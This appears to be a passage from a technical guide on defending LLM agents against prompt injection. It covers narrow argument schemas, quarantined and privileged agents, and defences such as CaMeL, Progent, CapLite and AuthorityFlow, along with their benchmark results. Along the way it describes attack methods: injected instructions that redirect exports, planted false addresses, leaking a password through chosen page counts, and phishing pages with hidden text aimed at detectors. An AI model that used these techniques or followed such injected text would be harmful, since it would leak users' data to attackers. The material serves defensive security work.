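Every rejection leaves a record, and a company might hope that a rise in rejections would reveal an attack. The total is a poor signal, because most rejections come from the model's own mistakes. Suppose an assistant handles a million runs, and 1,000 of them involve injected text. Suppose also that 20% of the injected runs and 5% of the ordinary ones produce at least one rejection, while attempts to write outside the exports folder occur in 5% of the injected runs and 0.01% of the ordinary ones (all figures are invented):

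| Runs with this rejection | Injected | Ordinary | Share with injected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 200 | 49,950 | 0.4% |
| Path outside the exports folder | 50 | 100 | 33% |

If the number of injected runs grew tenfold, the number of runs with a rejection would rise by less than 3%, too little to notice, but the number with a forbidden path would quadruple. Developers should count rejections separately for each field and rule, and set alarms on the rules that ordinary mistakes seldom break.

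Models differ in which schema rules they break without an attacker's influence. Ronacher found that some new Claude models add undeclared fields by themselves, so such a field isn't necessarily an attempt to smuggle out data. A model update or a changed schema can also cause a sudden rise in validation failures, so each log entry needs the model and schema versions. Failed ownership checks need a separate count, because a user's assistant rarely has an innocent reason to request several other people's reports.

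A log with few or no rejected calls is no evidence of safety. An attacker who knows the schema can write instructions that produce a valid call the first time, and MCP servers send their schemas to any client allowed to use the tools. GPT-Red practiced in a simulation, which shows that an attacker can also make the early mistakes where the target's operator has no log. Rejections are therefore more likely to expose careless attackers than skilled ones.

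The log should link each rejection to the run and to the documents the model read before the rejection. It can also store the rejected value for investigators, but, as with error messages, no language model should receive it. If several users' runs break the same rarely broken rule after the model reads the same document, someone should withdraw that document from the assistant while they inspect it.

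## Using narrow types against prompt injection

A schema can limit what an attacker's text achieves, though it can't show whether the user or the attacker wanted a call. A tool's argument schema limits what a manipulated model can send out. Developers can also apply a schema to what the model reads, so that only a few restricted values from an untrusted web page or report reach it.

### How much a field can carry

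The capacity of a field, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of values it accepts. If the model picks one of 8 known contacts, the field carries log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits. A six-digit identifier, with a million possible values, carries about 20 bits. A note of 200 printable ASCII characters, of which there are 95, has 95<sup>200</sup> possible values and carries about 1,314 bits. An attacker can use a note that long to send the recipient a message or to leak something the model has read.

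By this measure, the strict schema for `export_report` is still very wide:

| Field | Strict schema | Redesigned schema |
|---|---|---|
| `report_id` | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| `format` | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| `max_pages` | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| `output_file` | 313 bits | Removed |
| `recipient` | 1,662 bits | 3 bits |
| `note` | 3,285 bits | Removed |
| Total | About 5,290 bits | About 32 bits |

These figures count only the 95 plain characters. The patterns for `recipient` and `note` also allow other characters, so the true capacity of those fields is higher. Even the file name has room for a short sentence, since it can have up to 60 lower-case letters, digits and hyphens before its ending.

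The redesigned schema looks like this for a user with eight contacts:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "report_id": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 8,
                   "pattern": "^R-[0-9]{6}$" },
    "format":    { "enum": ["pdf", "csv"] },
    "recipient": { "enum": ["dana", "lee", "omar", "priya",
                            "ruth", "sam", "tomas", "yuki"] },
    "max_pages": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 200 }
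  },
  "required": ["report_id", "format", "recipient"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The application builds the list of recipients from the user's saved contacts, and the executor looks up the address and generates the file name. If users want the covering note back, the application can show a text box and pass what they type straight to the executor, so the model never handles it.

The contact list should not come from an address book that automatically saves everyone who writes to the user, because Kim could then add herself. The labels should also come from the company's directory, because the model reads them and a stranger could put instructions in a display name.

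As with the list of 40 employees, an attacker can still name any permitted recipient, so Kim can get the September figures if she is a contact. The report may also carry her text to Dana, or to an assistant that reads Dana's mail.

A patient attacker can get a secret out even through a narrow field. A random 16-character password holds about 105 bits. If Kim is a contact and the report is at least 200 pages long, `max_pages` can carry 7.6 bits per export, so 14 exports with chosen page counts would leak the whole password. Limiting the number of exports makes this harder, and dropping `max_pages` removes this channel.

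Capacity measures how much an attacker can say, not how much damage a choice can do. Choosing Kim takes only 3 bits.

### Separating the model that reads from the one that acts

A narrow argument schema leaves the attacker's text in front of the model that makes the calls. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, take it away from that model. Their design has two parts, with a schema between them:

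1. A *quarantined* agent reads the untrusted text. It has no control over the actions taken for the user.
2. It returns a *handoff*, which may contain only integers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. The provider's structured-output feature enforces the schema.
3. A *privileged* agent, which has the tools, reads the handoff and decides what to do.

The quarantined agent can also return free text as an *opaque variable*. The privileged agent can put such a variable in a calendar entry, for example, but can't read it.

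Earlier designs of this kind, such as the Dual LLM pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, let the privileged model handle untrusted text only through opaque variables. That doesn't work when the next action depends on the content. An agent can't fix a bug, for instance, without any information from the bug report.

Jacob and colleagues built three agents to test the idea. In the shopping agent, the quarantined part reduces each product review to two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and for its relevance. The calendar agent receives a list of time slots. The bug-fixing agent receives the type of bug, the expected scope of the fix, and a list of suspicious places in the code, each given as a file number, line numbers and a role. A planner without access to the bug report then drafts three plans, and a judge with access to it returns only the number of the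 best plan, which carries less than 2 bits of information.

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The first two agents had no measurable drop in performance, because they need little more from the text than a score or a time slot. The bug fixer succeeded about a third less often. Jacob and colleagues attribute this drop to the detail in a written bug report, and note that the agent's 45.0% success rate with the defence is close to what Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, achieved without one.

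The zeros result from the design rather than the particular attack texts, but they apply only to text that goes through the quarantine. The shopping agent still reads the rest of the product page directly, so a dishonest seller could put instructions in the description.

Numbers are also safe only within limits. An integer of 300 digits carries almost 1,000 bits, and a model might decode it as text, although Jacob and colleagues argue that an integer can't represent a command. An array of 200 numbers from 0 to 94 can hold exactly as much information as the 200-character note. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of arrays for this reason, and each integer needs a minimum and a maximum too.

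The schema is also hard to write. The bug fixer's handoff took considerable testing, and every application needs its own.

### Six patterns for restricted agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe a wider family of such designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they restrict what each agent can do. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

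| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker's text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it arrives in a result |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of calls before it reads any data | Change the arguments of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted value | Falsify the value for its own document |
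| Dual LLM | The privileged model moves untrusted text around without reading it | Falsify the text or value being moved |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Alter the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, such as a database query |

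The second pattern distinguishes the two conversations about Kim, which no check on the arguments could do. If the user asks for a summary, the plan contains no export, and hidden text in the report can't add one. But when the user does ask for an export, the pattern doesn't protect the recipient value if it comes from a document.

Narrow types matter most in the map-reduce pattern. In one example, an assistant must find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A prompt injection in a file can cause that file to be sent to the accounts department, but it can't make the assistant send anything else.

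Some of the paper's restrictions are looser. For a coding assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a quarantined model that turns third-party documentation into a formal description, with method names of at most 30 characters. If a name can use letters, digits and underscores, 30 characters carry about 179 bits, enough for an instruction of several words. They say a successful injection is unlikely under strict formatting, a weaker claim than they make for a true-or-false value.

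The paper applies the patterns to ten kinds of application, from a booking assistant to a medical chatbot. It argues for the security and usefulness of each design but doesn't measure either. Some of the designs have obvious drawbacks. For example, a database assistant that never reads its query results can't judge whether they answer the question.

### Tracking where a value came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti et al. presented in 2025, develops the code-then-execute pattern. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper about a successor, explains how CaMeL works. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. When the program needs structured information from untrusted text, a quarantined model without tools extracts it. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with the source it came from. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy,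 an ordinary function that checks the tags.

Suppose the privileged model writes this program for the request to send Dana the September report:

```python
report  = find_report("sales", "2026-09")
address = ask_reader("Find Dana's e-mail address", report.text)
export_report(report.id, recipient=address)
```

The program takes Dana's address from the report, where Kim may have planted a false one. The false address would pass a schema check, but its tag marks it as coming from the report's text. A policy that accepts recipients only from the user or the address book would therefore stop the call. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a similar case where an address extracted from an e-mail keeps its untrusted label until it reaches the sending tool.

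CaMeL also depends on schemas for what tools return. An ordinary agent can look at a result and work out its structure, but CaMeL's program has to handle the result before any model has seen it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents. To get reasonable results, every tool description needed a full return schema, which the original evaluation had also added. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job for each set of tools.

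In later tests by other researchers, CaMeL also stopped nearly all attacks but completed far fewer tasks. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL cut attack success on a set of newly generated cases from 17.5% to 2.5%, but completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, another defence, let 7.5% of the attacks through and completed 90% of the tasks.

CaMeL also uses many more tokens than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a rise from about 13,000 to 456,000 output tokens over 17 tasks. The defended agent had up to five attempts at each task, which may account for part of the increase.

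### A policy for each task

An argument schema has to allow every call that any user might need. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) narrows the allowed calls for each task, using policies that list rules about tool names and arguments. A rule can require an argument to have an exact value or match a pattern, or it can leave the argument unrestricted. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. For Dana's report, a policy might allow `export_report` only with `dana` as the recipient.

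In Progent, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An *SMT solver*, a program that settles logical questions about such rules, then compares the old policy with the new one. If the new policy allows only calls that the old one allowed, the change narrows the policy and takes effect at once. If it allows additional calls, somebody has to approve it. A company can also set Progent to refuse all such expansions or to approve them all, but approving them all removes the protection.

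Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. The agents remained about as useful as before on both benchmarks. Only 6% of the policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval.

The guarantee has a gap when the initial policy is broad. In the paper's example, the agent may at first send a Slack message to anyone, and a lookup then narrows the recipient to `alice`. An attacker who controlled the source of that value could narrow the recipient to their own name instead, also without approval.

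In another version of the approach, *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) writes the policies in JSON Schema itself and combines them with a scan for suspicious patterns. The system blocked all 48 attacks its developers had selected. It also blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls, all of them database queries that contained an "or" condition.

### When the model can't write its own policy

Progent and CaMeL both rely on something a language model writes, either a policy or a program. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, tested what happens when that model is small. They ran both systems on AgentDojo with 15 open-weight models, 13 of which had between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters, and compared them with a design of their own:

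| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.66% | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 4.85% | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 0.14% | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0% | 28.1% | 17,100 |

Progent's policies let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models and blocked many of the agents' attempted calls. CaMeL's mistakes were safer but left more work undone, because a faulty program usually did nothing. With one model, 68% of runs ended without a working program. Both systems were designed mainly for large hosted models, so these results shouldn't count against their use with those models. But within the Qwen3 family, attack success under Progent rose from 3.0% to 14.2% as the models grew, because the larger ones followed injected instructions more readily and their policies didn't offset this.

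CapLite derives its policy from the tool schemas by fixed rules. It treats most arguments of a tool that changes something as *authority fields*, which decide whom or what the call affects. Free text, dates, true-or-false values and `enum` choices are exceptions. A run then goes as follows:

1. A planner that sees only the request and the tool descriptions commits to a list of calls that change something, with placeholders for values it doesn't know.
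2. A reader looks things up with tools that only read data.
3. Code extracts possible values from the results, and the model picks one for each placeholder.
4. Before each call, code checks that every authority field exactly matches a value in the user's request. If the value appears only in a tool's result, CapLite asks the user.

With CapLite, injected text can't add a tool call or redirect one to a recipient the user didn't name, but it can still change a date, the content of a message or the final answer. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded. That count excludes the one AgentDojo goal that requires only adding a sentence to the answer, which CapLite doesn't protect against.

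CapLite completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. In 43% of the failures, the plan left out a call that the task needed. Requests for confirmation accounted for 8% to 12% of failures, because the test had no user to answer them. Some of those tasks could succeed with a real user, who would be interrupted more often.

### Poisoned parameters

An attacker doesn't need to add a call if the user has already asked for a suitable one. As with the forged bill, a false fact is enough. Suppose the user wants the September report sent to Dana, and a document in the archive falsely gives a new address for her. The agent uses the right tool to export the right report, but sends it to the wrong person. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this *parameter poisoning*.

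Their defence, AuthorityFlow, checks whether the source of a value had any business supplying it:

1. It divides the tool results into passages and rates how far each source can be trusted. From the user's request, it decides which passage may establish which fact, and it fixes this decision before it looks at the arguments.
2. For each argument, it traces the facts that the value depends on and the passages that support them.
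3. It accepts the value only if the passages really support those facts *and* come from sources allowed to establish them.

In the example, Dana's address may come from the address book but not from an archived document. The document could still supply the sales total for a summary, because permission depends on how the task uses the information.

Wang and colleagues built 144 pairs of test cases on top of AgentDojo, each pair with the same task once with and once without an attack. With Qwen3.6-27B as the agent, the results were:

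| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.06% | 90.28% | 3.47% |
| CaMeL with policies | 0.69% | 43.75% | 29.17% |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.03% | 82.64% | 27.08% |
| AuthorityFlow with repair | 9.03% | 84.72% | 58.33% |

Attack success fell from 93% to 9%, or from 134 of 144 attacks to 13. With GPT-4o as the agent, the rate fell from 57.64% to 5.56%. AuthorityFlow on its own finished only 27% of the tasks under attack, because blocking a poisoned call doesn't complete the user's task. The version with repair proposes a new value and checks it again.

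The check on sources contributed most to the defense. When the researchers removed it, 62.50% of the attacks succeeded, because the attacker's text did support the attacker's value. Removing only the check on support raised the success rate to 28.47%.

AuthorityFlow is more useful than CaMeL on these tasks but less secure. Its results depend on which language model does the checking. With Llama 3.3 70B, 24.31% of the attacks succeeded. Wang and colleagues list the checking model's resistance to more elaborate attacks as a remaining problem. Their figures also come from a benchmark they designed for this kind of attack.

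A narrow type helps against prompt injection even if nothing checks whether a source is trustworthy. The redesigned `export_report` only lets the model choose a contact, so a planted address is useless. At most, an attacker could get the model to choose Lee instead of Dana.

### False answers in a valid form

Restricted values keep instructions out, but an attacker can still fill a valid handoff with false information, so Jacob and colleagues exclude deception from their guarantee. For example, a quarantined model that has read an injected instruction may answer "yes" when the correct answer is "no", and both answers fit the schema.

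Phishing detection shows that even a one-bit answer can do harm if it is wrong. A phishing page imitates a trusted site to steal passwords, and its author controls nearly everything that a detector reads. *Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) describes pages with hidden text that presents the site as a security exercise, and others with text meant to break the format of the detector's answer. A schema can catch the broken format but not a well-formed verdict that the page is harmless, and a user who trusts that verdict may type in a password.

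The harm from a false value depends on how the application uses it. If a false "yes" puts an extra file in the accounts department's inbox, someone deletes it, but if it releases a payment, that single bit can do as much harm as an injected command.

Developers can limit the damage by combining many answers, as the shopping agent does when it takes the median review score. If nine honest reviews score 8 and a false one scores 0, the mean falls to 7.2 but the median stays at 8. An attacker would have to write about half the reviews to control the median. Processing each document separately also helps, because hidden text in a CV can then raise that CV's score but can't lower anybody else's.

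Neither method works when the answer depends on a single document. The application should then compare the answer with a trusted record, such as the purchase order behind an invoice, or leave the decision to a person.

### What narrow types cost in usefulness

Much of what people want from an assistant is free text, such as summaries and letters, which can't be usefully expressed as true-or-false values or choices from a list. Critics of narrow types can also point to the measurements, in which the bug fixer lost a third of its successes and CaMeL often lost half or more.

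Even a simple list of permitted recipients can do more harm than good. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a strict list of payees with two recent models on 20 AgentDojo banking cases. Both models resisted every attack without the list. Adding it reduced the share of ordinary tasks they completed from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

The objection is strongest where an action has to depend on free text. In Progent's example, the user asks the agent to do whatever Alice's e-mail says. The e-mail is untrusted but also contains the instructions, so a plan made beforehand can't contain the right calls, and no small set of values can express every task Alice might write. Progent asks the user for approval when the policy has to allow more. That may be the best available answer, but it again relies on a user who may be too tired to check what they approve.

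Free text is less of a problem when it only has to reach a reader. A quarantined model can summarise the September report, and the application can show the summary to the user as plain text, without links or images. The summary may be slanted or false, but it can't send data out. The same model can draft a letter for the user to read and send. In both cases the text is unrestricted, but the model that writes it has no tools.

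Search tools fall in between. A query to the company's own archive needs free text and does little harm, while a query to an outside search engine can leak anything the model has read. Finalizing the outside queries before the agent opens any private document prevents this leak, but the agent then can't use what it finds in those documents to refine its search.

This suggests giving the sales assistant different limits for different jobs. It can read and summarise anything the user is allowed to see, but only in a part of the system that can't send anything. Exports go through the redesigned tool, and the user must first add any new recipient as a contact. Users lose the automatic covering note and some convenience with new customers, but this matters little for a tool that mostly sends known reports to known people. A research assistant that follows leads across the open web would lose most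 of its value under the same rules.
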